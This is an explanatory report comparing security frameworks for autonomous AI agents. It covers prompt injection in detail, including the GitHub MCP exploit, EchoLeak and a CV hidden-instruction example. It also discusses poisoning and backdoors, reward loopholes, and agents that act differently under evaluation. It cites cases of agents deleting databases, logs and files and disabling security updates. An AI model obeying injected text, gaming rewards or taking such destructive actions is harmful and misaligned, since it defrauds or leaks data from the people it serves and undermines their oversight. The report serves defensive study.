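# Security frameworks for autonomous AI agents: build, configuration, runtime, ecosystem and accountability risks

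## AI agents, their parts, and what a security framework is

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, with limited human direction. An agent can send an email, change a file or pay an invoice itself, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. Mistakes and manipulation therefore have direct effects when an agent is involved. A security framework is an organised account of a system's risks, usually with safeguards, that people use to design, check or govern the system.

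Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote one such framework, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a co-author, announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance includes a scenario in which a company lets a procurement agent handle its purchasing, with access to email, contracts and the payment system. If the agent also remembers suppliers from one week to the next, it has all the usual parts of an agent.

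### The parts of an agent and one working cycle

An AI agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates more text. On its own, an LLM cannot take actions such as making a payment. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, and passes back the results. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses nearly the same words to define an "SI agent", which means an AI agent. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted in September 2026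 for AI in general.

The procurement agent's tools are a mailbox, a contract database and a payment system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Each tool comes with a plain-language description, which the model relies on when it picks a tool.

A typical piece of work goes like this:

1. An email arrives from a supplier with an invoice for €4,000. Anybody who knows the address can write to it, so an outsider's words are now inside the system.
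2. The scaffolding builds the context, meaning the whole text that the model will process at this step. It contains the developer's standing instructions, an employee's request to deal with the week's invoices, stored notes about the supplier, and the email.
3. The model generates its next output. It might produce a line of reasoning and then a request for a tool, here to fetch the contract with this supplier.
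4. The scaffolding turns the request into a real call to the contract database, using the agent's own login.
5. The contract comes back and joins the context. The model compares the prices and requests the next tool, which is the one that approves payments.
6. The scaffolding saves a note for next time, perhaps that the supplier has changed banks.

This alternation of reasoning, action and observation is usually called the ReAct pattern (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The loop can run many times before the agent finishes a task.

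A trust boundary is a line in a system where information or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The email crosses one when it enters the system, and so does the contract, though less obviously, since the supplier may have drafted half of it. The payment request crosses another when it leaves. Before that point the model has only produced text, but sending the request commits the company's money and reputation. People most easily overlook the boundary at memory. A stranger's claim about a new bank account can be stored as a note, which the scaffolding supplies a month later as if the company had established the claim itself.

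### The basic vocabulary of security

Security specialists usually sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see information, such as the prices a rival supplier has offered. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters records or actions, so a contract keeps the terms both sides agreed to. A fraudulent payment is a failure of integrity. Availability means that the system works when people need it, which it doesn't if an agent is stuck in a loop while invoices pile up.

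A threat is anything that could cause such harm, whether a fraudster, a careless employee or a faulty model. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, such as a payment tool that accepts new bank details without checking them. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is a safeguard that reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm, such as a rule that someone phones the supplier before the first payment to a new account.

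Least privilege and complete mediation are two controls that come up constantly in writing about agents. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its present task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines complete mediation as having a program check every request that crosses the security boundary against a written policy, with no way to bypass the check. This program is called a reference monitor. For the procurement agent, it could be a small piece of code in front of the payment system that blocks any payment above a limit, whatever the model has requested.

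### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent retrieves, in which case the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. A supplier could hide a similar sentence in an invoice.

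Older software had a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents apart from the command so that the database can never treat them as an instruction. Operating systems can similarly separate data from code by marking a region of memory as writeable or executable, but not both.

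An LLM has no equivalent. The scaffolding joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Markers show where each kind of text begins and ends, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that nothing in the architecture enforces them and that the email goes through the same computation as the instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that untrusted text can imitate trusted text because the two have no separate levels of privilege.

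Developers can train a model to give marked instructions more weight, or filter its input. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such defences reduce the risk but do not remove it. The studies it covers are hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and measures of success. One benchmark in the review tested 30 agents with tools on 1,054 cases, and attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded in about a quarter of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this figure is a poor guide to current failure rates, but the explanation for the weakness does not depend on it.

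David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Six months later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes ranked lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The next day, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

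Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, question whether prompt injection is really a problem of commands hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should grant the request depends on whether the claim is true. A defence that stops the agent from acting on anything in an email will block honest requests as well as false ones.

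To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One version in each pair claimed some authority for its request and the other did not. Two widely used injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is not very surprising, since the filters look for the vocabulary of known attacks and these emails avoided it, but it shows what such filters miss. The researchers then argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always supply a false statement that would justify the action if it were true.

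Their argument depends on the agent having no independent way to check claims, but a company can often provide one. If managers record approvals in the purchasing system, the procurement agent can check there instead of relying on the email. This won't work for every claim, since few companies keep a record of which clients are about to leave, but it works for many claims that involve money.

### Why a bad output matters more once it triggers an action

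If the same hidden sentence reaches a chatbot that only summarises invoices, the employee gets a misleading summary and has a chance to notice. In the procurement agent, the output becomes a tool call, and the payment may go through before anyone checks it. David C judges the impact by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. By that measure, an agent that can only read contracts exposes the company to a leak, and one that can also approve payments exposes it to theft as well.

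The same reasoning applies without an attacker. A model that misreads €4,000 as €40,000 does little damage if it is only writing a summary. NIST made this distinction in its request for information, which asked only about agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves and left out chatbots and search assistants that do not act autonomously.

David C relays a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A supplier isn't allowed to approve payments, so the procurement agent shouldn't be allowed to either while it handles the supplier's email. It could still extract the amount and draft a recommendation, and a separate step that doesn't receive the email's text could approve the payment. The rule makes the system less convenient, and a false amount can still reach the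 later step, but instructions in the email can no longer trigger a payment directly.

### Four things called frameworks

People use the word "framework" for at least four kinds of document, and they answer different questions.

A risk taxonomy classifies what can go wrong. The joint guidance contains one, with groups for privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Another is the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a list of agent risks from December 2025. These taxonomies can include accidents as well as attacks.

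A catalogue of attack techniques describes how an attacker would carry out an attack. The best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, presents a "taxonomy", but it too classifies attacks. It groups them by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026, and it is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agents and has a new index for them.

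A set of controls lists measures for addressing security risks. The standard American example is NIST's SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. It is much older than AI agents, and most of its controls would apply to the procurement agent's login and database as they would to any other system's.

A governance process specifies who decides, on what evidence, and who is accountable for the result. Examples include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the framework that the OCC, the regulator of US national banks, has written for its examiners. The OCC framework covers permitted uses, risk tiers, human control, accountability and audit, and it applies to payments among other things. A bank that ran the procurement agent would have to show an examiner how it had dealt with each of these areas.

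Many documents combine several kinds. The joint guidance follows its taxonomy with long lists of controls, grouped by whether the reader designs, develops, deploys or operates agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem. Cisco had an interest in making this point because it was presenting its own framework, but the point is correct. The gaps are partly a result of the documents' different purposes. A team with only a taxonomy knows that a supplier's email could hijack a payment, but it still has to find out how attackers do this, choose safeguards, and decide who may accept the remaining risk.

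### Agent security as part of ordinary cyber security

The six agencies behind the joint guidance advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than set up a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on software and hardware, communicate over networks, and face most of the same threats as other IT systems. A stolen password gives an attacker access to the procurement agent's mailbox just as it would to a clerk's. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts any agent, and nearly everything on the list is familiar: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is done, checks on software suppliers, and rehearsed incident plans. NIST, NSA and CISA took the same approach in October 2026 when they built their incident practices on NIST's existing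 Cybersecurity Framework.

Past attacks give this view some support. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and matches each to at least one long-established principle that the system violated. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have. But the researchers chose the cases and matched them to principles with hindsight, so the exercise does not show that a developer could easily have applied the principles beforehand. The researchers give several reasons why this is hard.

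One reason is that a conventional security policy covers a program with a fixed purpose. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for, and can list the permissions it needs at installation. The procurement agent gets its task in a sentence of English, and the task can change partway through, such as when an invoice turns out to need a currency conversion or a message to the legal department. A person or a system then has to work out the right permissions as the task changes.

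The policy also depends on something that software cannot check at the point of enforcement. The company wants the agent to pay only legitimate invoices, but the reference monitor in front of the payment system receives an account number and an amount, which do not show whether an invoice is legitimate. A program can reliably check a payment limit or a list of approved accounts, but these checks only approximate what the company wants, and a well-made fraud may pass them.

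Agents can also threaten security without an intruder. NIST's request for information lists, among the new risks, models that no one has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running, and which switches off security updates because they require a restart. Every login is genuine and every action is within the agent's permissions, so intrusion detection tools may not flag anything unusual.

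A second LLM can judge each of an agent's actions and interpret a phrase like "legitimate invoice", which a fixed rule cannot. The joint guidance recommends a version of this safeguard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that models can help in this way but objects to relying on them for the final decision. A conventional reference monitor gives predictable answers that engineers can check against a specification, but a second LLM has no such specification. An attacker who can get text to the first model may also find wording that gets past both.

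## How frameworks divide the risks of AI agents

The agencies' joint guidance advises companies to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, but it still sorts the risks into classes specific to agents. Other frameworks sort much the same risks by type of attack, by layer of the system, or by comparison with human society. The choice of categories has practical effects because people tend to look for safeguards under the heading where they have put the risk.

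### The five classes in the joint guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate each of their five classes of risk with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from the access an agent has. In the procurement scenario, the company reviews the agent's permissions only when the agent starts work, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the workflow gains the agent's authority and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is made under the agent's real identity. This class also covers stolen or shared credentials, which let an attacker pass as an agent.

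Design and configuration risks come from how people build and configure a system. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that uses a third-party scheduling component whose privileges nobody has properly reviewed. The system checks permissions only at start-up and reuses the result, so an attacker who compromises the component can keep calling account-management functions. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker can then move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

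Behaviour risks cover what an agent does, whether or not somebody provoked it. In one scenario, an insider asks a software-patching agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority to order this. Other behaviour risks are that an agent meets a goal literally but defeats its purpose, or behaves differently when it is being evaluated.

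Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. For example, a small fault can make a group of agents replan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some steps then fail, and an agent invents output. Other agents accept it as true and one of them selects a malicious outside tool, so no single bug accounts for the damage.

In the accountability scenario, several agents help approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and no one can tell from the scattered logs which agent or design choice caused the error.

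The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later issued its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September. This edition keeps the same five classes but words the opening slightly differently. For example, it defines agents as systems that rely on an LLM, while the May text also allowed other AI models.

### Safeguards by stage of work

The joint guidance groups its safeguards by stage of work, unlike its risks. Advice on designing agents is mainly for developers and includes giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and deciding when a person must approve an action. Advice on developing them is for developers and vendors and covers testing, simulated attacks and checks on third-party components. Advice on deploying and operating them is for vendors and the organisations that run agents. Before deployment, they should work out who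 might attack the system and how, and then grant access in phases. Once the agent is running, they should monitor it and issue credentials for powerful actions only when they are needed.

The agencies do not match each risk to its safeguards, so readers have to do the matching themselves. Measures against excessive access, for example, appear under all four stages. This is inconvenient for a company with a specific worry about its procurement agent, but a company that bought the agent ready-made can go straight to the stages it controls and skip advice about training that only the developer could follow.

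### Five categories by origin

Sorting the risks by where they arise gives slightly different categories, which are more useful for deciding when to look for each risk.

| Category | What it covers | Where the joint guidance puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A flaw that enters the agent's model, code or bundled components before release | Partly design and configuration; poisoned training data is under behaviour |
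| Configuration | A danger created by the permissions, identity, defaults or boundaries given to an agent for a deployment | Privilege, and most of design and configuration |
| Runtime | A danger that arises from what the agent reads, decides and does while working, with or without an attacker | Behaviour; invented answers are mainly under accountability |
| Ecosystem | A danger that arises from connections to other agents, outside tools, registries and shared services | Structure; some third-party components are under design and configuration |
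| Accountability | The danger that nobody can reconstruct, attribute, explain or answer for an action | Accountability |

The fit is good for accountability and for privilege, and poor in three places.

The joint guidance has no class for flaws that exist before release. It lists poisoned training data under behaviour, next to prompt injection, as a way for an attacker to manipulate an agent. This is a reasonable description of the effect, since the agent makes bad decisions. But a company that treats poisoned data as a behaviour problem may rely on monitoring the agent, when the best time to find the bad data is before training.

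The agencies mention third-party components under design and configuration when a component has too many privileges, and under structure when the problem is where it came from, as with a malicious tool published under a name close to that of a legitimate one. If components are classified by origin, one that the developer bundles with the agent is a build risk, and one that the agent fetches while working is an ecosystem risk.

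More surprisingly, the agencies treat hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, as an accountability risk. This is apparently because an agent may draw on the model's internal knowledge without making this clear, which leaves the user unable to tell what an answer is based on. They also list it under structure, where one agent's false output misleads the next. But the error itself arises at runtime, and it would still be an error if the system kept perfect records.

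These risks don't fit into a single category because the categories describe different aspects of harm. "Privilege" refers to a cause of harm, "behaviour" to how harm appears, and "accountability" to what people can establish afterwards, so one event can easily belong to all three.

### The ten entries of the OWASP list

The OWASP Agentic Top 10 is narrower and more concrete. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list and linked several of its entries to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. The prefix ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group responsible for the list.

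The descriptions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead. OWASP does not use the categories in the last two columns, and some placements are debatable.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Main category | Also involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email, document or other input redirects the agent to an attacker's aim | Runtime | Configuration |
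| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, often within its permissions | Runtime | Configuration |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with inherited or leaked authority that it should not have | Configuration | Ecosystem |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model, prompt or agent brings in malicious behaviour | Ecosystem | Build |
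| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code | Runtime | Build, configuration |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory or context steers later work | Runtime | Ecosystem |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Ecosystem | Build |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error or attack spreads through linked agents | Ecosystem | Runtime |
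| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but false explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | Runtime | Accountability |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Runtime | Ecosystem |

On this reading, six of the ten entries are mainly runtime risks, three are ecosystem risks and one is a configuration risk. None is mainly a build or accountability risk.

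OWASP's older list for LLM applications covers part of the missing build category with an entry for data and model poisoning, which a team using only the agentic list would miss. Accountability is present too, but as a remedy. Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything with its origin, so that people can audit the agent and respond quickly to incidents. The joint guidance treats poor records as a risk in themselves. That seems right for a bank or a public body, which may have to explain even a correct decision.

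The entries also overlap, as Sotiropoulos's examples show. To illustrate ASI09, he describes an assistant that tells a finance employee a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. An investigator could classify this as memory poisoning or as misplaced trust, depending on whether they are more interested in how the incident began or how it ended.

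The six agencies recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS for planning a deployment, but they say existing frameworks concentrate on the weaknesses of LLMs and may miss attacks unique to agents. However, the OWASP document they name in this criticism is the LLM list, and they include the agentic list among their further resources without comment.

### Dividing the system into layers

A framework can divide an agent into parts and identify what might go wrong in each, instead of listing attacks. The best-known example is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes. It comes from *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system.

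*MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, a page by the threat-modeling company IriusRisk, lists the framework's seven original layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. An analyst examines each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. For the procurement agent, the analyst would examine the model, the supplier data, the scaffolding, the servers and so on, including parts that have never been involved in an incident. An analyst working from a list of known attacks would have less reason to inspect those parts.

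*Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026) assigns most threats to more than one layer. For example, approval fatigue, in which people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them, belongs to both the compliance and ecosystem layers. A confused deputy that appears when one agent hands work to another falls under both the framework and ecosystem layers.

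The second version of MAESTRO has ten layers in three operational domains. The Cloud Security Alliance now describes governance, safety, monitoring and identity as layers that cut across the others. This makes sense because a stolen login can matter almost anywhere in the system, but it also makes the framework harder to learn. A guide titled *MAESTRO* presents the method as a complement to OWASP's threat taxonomy. That is probably the best way to use it, since analysts can use the layers to decide where to look and the taxonomy to decide which threats to look for.

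Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, propose only four layers, ordered by the stages of a typical attack. Harmful text enters through the context and instruction layer, leads to an action in the tool and action layer, leaves a lasting trace in the state and persistence layer, and spreads through the ecosystem and automation layer. For example, an agent reads a fraudulent supplier email, approves a payment, and saves a note about the new bank account, which a scheduled job uses the following month.

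The order shows a defender several places to interrupt the attack. A filter might miss the email, but a check on new bank details could still stop the payment, and a record of where each note came from could stop the next one. Xu and Chen argue that most current defences protect one component and do little to stop attacks from moving between layers.

However, attacks do not always start in the first layer. Xu and Chen place malicious plugins in the ecosystem layer, the last of the four, although attackers often get in through a plugin. The boundaries between layers can also be unclear. Harmful text returned by a tool counts as an attack on the context layer, and a misleading tool description counts as an attack on the tool layer, but in both cases the model reads text that an attacker wrote. Because the scheme is organized around attacks, it has no natural place for serious mistakes that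 an agent makes unaided, or for missing records.

### The comparison with human society

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) argues that frameworks built around software components overlook harm that comes from interaction between agents. Its 4C framework has four dimensions, each with a human counterpart. Core is the agent's "digital body" and covers its memory, tools, permissions and the machines it runs on. Connection corresponds to social life and covers communication, delegation and trust between agents. Cognition corresponds to the mind and covers how the agent forms beliefs, goals and plans. Compliance corresponds to law and government.

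The paper illustrates this with a team of agents that responds to security incidents. An attacker who inserts a false memory that a machine is already isolated attacks Core. If an agent misreads a log and the others repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus, the failure is in Connection. An agent that aims to close tickets quickly, whether or not it has solved the problem, has a Cognition failure. If nobody can later tell who approved a shutdown, the failure is in Compliance.

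The comparison draws attention to failures that happen while every login is valid and every tool works. It is less useful for classifying incidents consistently. Abuadbba and colleagues discuss two incidents from July 2025 in which coding agents reportedly destroyed data. In one, Replit's agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change the software. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI misinterpreted a failed command and then deleted a user's files. They put the Replit incident under Cognition because the agent's planning lacked effective limits, and the Gemini incident under Compliance because the agent acted outside its authorised scope, but each reason would fit the other incident about as well.

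Abuadbba and colleagues also classify some risks differently from OWASP. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing for OWASP, use it as their example of goal hijacking. Abuadbba and colleagues treat it as a Compliance failure, arguing that an organisation can have the right policy on paper and still leak data if nothing enforces the policy inside its tools. Both descriptions are accurate, but under the first the problem would go to the engineers who handle untrusted text, and under the second to the people responsible for policy and audit.

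Abuadbba and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say it still needs metrics, benchmarks and tools. For now, it is more useful for prompting discussion than for classifying incidents.

### Several labels for each threat

Two of the researchers behind 4C, Abuadbba and Nepal, also worked on a taxonomy from September 2026 that gives up the search for a single correct heading. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe each threat with four sets of labels, based on a review of 66 studies:

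T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S stands for the surfaces affected, such as the agent's reasoning, memory or tools. B is the boundary the threat crosses, for example between an agent and a tool or between two agents. P is the security property that fails, such as confidentiality, availability or something more specific to agents, like goal integrity, which means that the agent keeps pursuing the objective its owner authorised. A records the kinds of system in which researchers have tested the threat, from a single agent to various arrangements of several agents.

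A threat can have any number of labels in each set. For an instruction hidden in a tool's response, B is the boundary between agent and tool, S is reasoning and planning, and P may be the integrity of actions and authorisation. These labels separate where a threat enters from where it takes effect, whereas a single heading such as "tool risks" combines the two. The last set, A, shows where the evidence is thin. If A contains only "single agent", none of the reviewed studies tested the attack on a group of agents. Baek and colleagues add that this does not mean a group would be safe.

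The scheme produces too many combinations of labels for a manager to work through. It has eight surfaces, seven boundaries and eight properties, so even with one label from each set there are 448 possible combinations, before counting architecture. The scheme suits a database of threats or a comparison of studies, where a reader can search by whichever label matters.

It also leaves out the order of events. An attack in which a poisoned memory causes a harmful tool call can get the same labels as one in which a harmful tool response poisons the memory, although a defender would want to step in at different points. Xu and Chen's four layers are cruder but do preserve the order.

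### A test case: the GitHub MCP exploit

An attack from May 2025 is a good test of these schemes because it involves several weaknesses at once. GitHub, a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories, provides an MCP server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how a stranger could use the server to obtain private information.

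The researchers created a user with one public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one with hidden aims. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in it that the project's author was not widely recognised and asked the reader to look through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about them. The user then gave the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, an ordinary request to look at the open issues.

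The agent read the issue, followed its instructions and opened the private repositories. It then proposed a change to the public repository, where anyone on the internet could read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. By default, the software asked the user to confirm each tool call, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

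This demonstration used repositories set up for the purpose, so it shows that the attack works but is not evidence that anyone was harmed. The server contained no bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, which let the agent reach the private data. Willison attributes the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The attack fails if any of the three is missing.

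OWASP classifies the exploit under ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present it as a case of poisoned components, and his slides describe a similar attack in which malicious metadata makes a GitHub tool return misleading output. The classification makes some sense because the harmful text reached the agent through an outside service, but Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works even when the tools are fully trusted. The usual supply chain safeguards, such as signed components and fixed versions, would have confirmed that the user had GitHub's official server but would not have prevented the leak.

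Three other OWASP entries describe the event at least as well. The issue hijacked the agent's goal (ASI01), the agent misused legitimate tools (ASI02), and it had more access than the task needed (ASI03). In the joint guidance, the exploit would fall under privilege because of the agent's excess access, under behaviour because of the injected text, and under structure, where the agencies warn that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model.

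The layered schemes describe the sequence better. In Xu and Chen's scheme, the attack passes from the context layer to the tool layer and does not need the other two layers. In MAESTRO, it resembles two threats that Huang describes: injected text that shifts the agent's intent, and tools that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. Together, these threats involve the model, framework and ecosystem layers.

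4C does not clearly classify this exploit. Prompt injection is a Core threat, but the reasoning that put EchoLeak under Compliance would put this exploit there too. Under the labels of Baek and colleagues, the affected surfaces are reasoning and tools, the boundary is between agent and tool, the failed properties are confidentiality and the integrity of actions, and the architecture is a single agent. This is the fullest of the four descriptions, although it omits that the user could have prevented the leak by granting less access.

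### Whether categories should be exclusive

Placing each risk in exactly one category makes incident totals add up and helps a company that divides responsibility among teams know which team is in charge. If the GitHub exploit belongs to four categories, four teams may each assume that another is dealing with it.

Most schemes use one set of headings to answer several questions. At least three should be kept separate: where a flaw enters, where it shows, and who can fix it. Poisoned training data, for example, enters during the build and shows at runtime, and the model's developer has to fix it. The joint guidance files poisoned data under behaviour, which describes where the flaw shows. Baek and colleagues separate where a flaw enters from where it shows, but have no label for who can fix it. The agencies come closest to providing one by dividing safeguards into four stages and giving the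 intended audience for each.

In the GitHub case, the damage appeared at runtime, in a public proposal that contained a salary, but it is harder to say where the flaw entered. The model's inability to separate instructions from data dates from its construction, the broad access came from the user's settings, and the malicious text arrived while the agent was working. A sensible rule is to classify an exploit by the earliest condition that somebody could realistically have removed. Nobody knows how to remove the model's weakness, but the user could have restricted the access, so the exploit counts mainly as a configuration risk, with runtime as a second label. Applying the rule takes judgement, and the answer would change if someone found a way to build models that resist injection.

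Invariant Labs argue that GitHub cannot fix this problem alone, because the server has no fault to patch. They mainly propose a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session, so an agent that had read the public issues could not then open the private repositories. The rule would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs sell software that enforces such rules, but their reasoning holds regardless. A user can get a similar result by connecting the agent with a token that covers only the public repository.

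GitHub could still prevent some leaks. In August 2025, it began scanning what agents send to and from public repositories through its server for passwords, access tokens and similar secrets (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one of the most damaging uses of the attack. It would probably not have stopped the original demonstration, which exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad rather than secrets of this kind.

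## Risks that enter while an agent is built

Build risks are flaws already present when a developer releases an agent, whether in the model, the agent's own code, a bundled tool, or a software package the code depends on. A company that buys a ready-made procurement agent gets these flaws with it. Careful settings can limit the damage, but usually only the developer can remove the flaws.

### How flaws get in

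Risks can first enter through the data used to train the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that corrupted training data can degrade or bias an agent's decisions. For example, an attacker might add fake purchasing records in which one supplier is always the best choice. An attacker can also try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or pattern appears in the input.

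Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, propose a seven-layer framework whose controls include records of where data came from, integrity checks, and detection of poisoning and backdoors. They evaluated it by matching its layers to the attack tactics in MITRE ATLAS. This shows that each tactic corresponds to part of the framework, but not that the detection works.

Training can also go wrong when the data is clean. A model rewarded for doing well on some measure may learn loopholes that raise its score. For example, a reward for closing invoices quickly, set during the build, may lead the procurement agent to approve doubtful ones at runtime. The agencies advise developers to include security constraints in the training goals and to use adversarial tests to look for loopholes. The agencies also trace hallucination partly to training, because developers usually train LLMs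 to produce answers that people rate highly rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Ordinary bugs in the software an agent is built on can also introduce risks. Some agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, an open-source Python library and gateway that lets software call models from many providers. LiteLLM (2026) describes a logging fault from March that could copy users' secret keys, in plain text, into records that administrators could read. In another case, a one-line change passed records of failed requests through a function that hides credentials. Under certain conditions, the records then roughly doubled in size with every retry, and in September one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory. LiteLLM had fixed this fault in its main code two days before it declared the affected version stable, but hadn't added the fix to that version.

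No attacker was involved in either case. Such bugs are build risks if they are in the released agent, whether a person or a coding model wrote the faulty line. Unsafe code that an agent writes during a task is a runtime risk, which OWASP covers in ASI05.

Attackers can also get in through packages written by other people. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public registry of Python software, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a change in these attacks. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, but in newer attacks criminals insert malware into packages that many people already use. The malware steals credentials from the developers who install it, and the criminals use those credentials to infect more packages.

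Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they are plain text. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that editing a description can change an agent's behaviour while the code and version numbers stay the same, and that conventional supply chain tools do not check for this. The agencies say that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A developer who describes the payment tool as "the best way to resolve any invoice" could cause the agent to pay invoices it should have queried. As with other components, a description counts as a build risk only if the developer sets it before release.

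### The Amazon Q compromise

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, released a version that contained an attacker's instructions.

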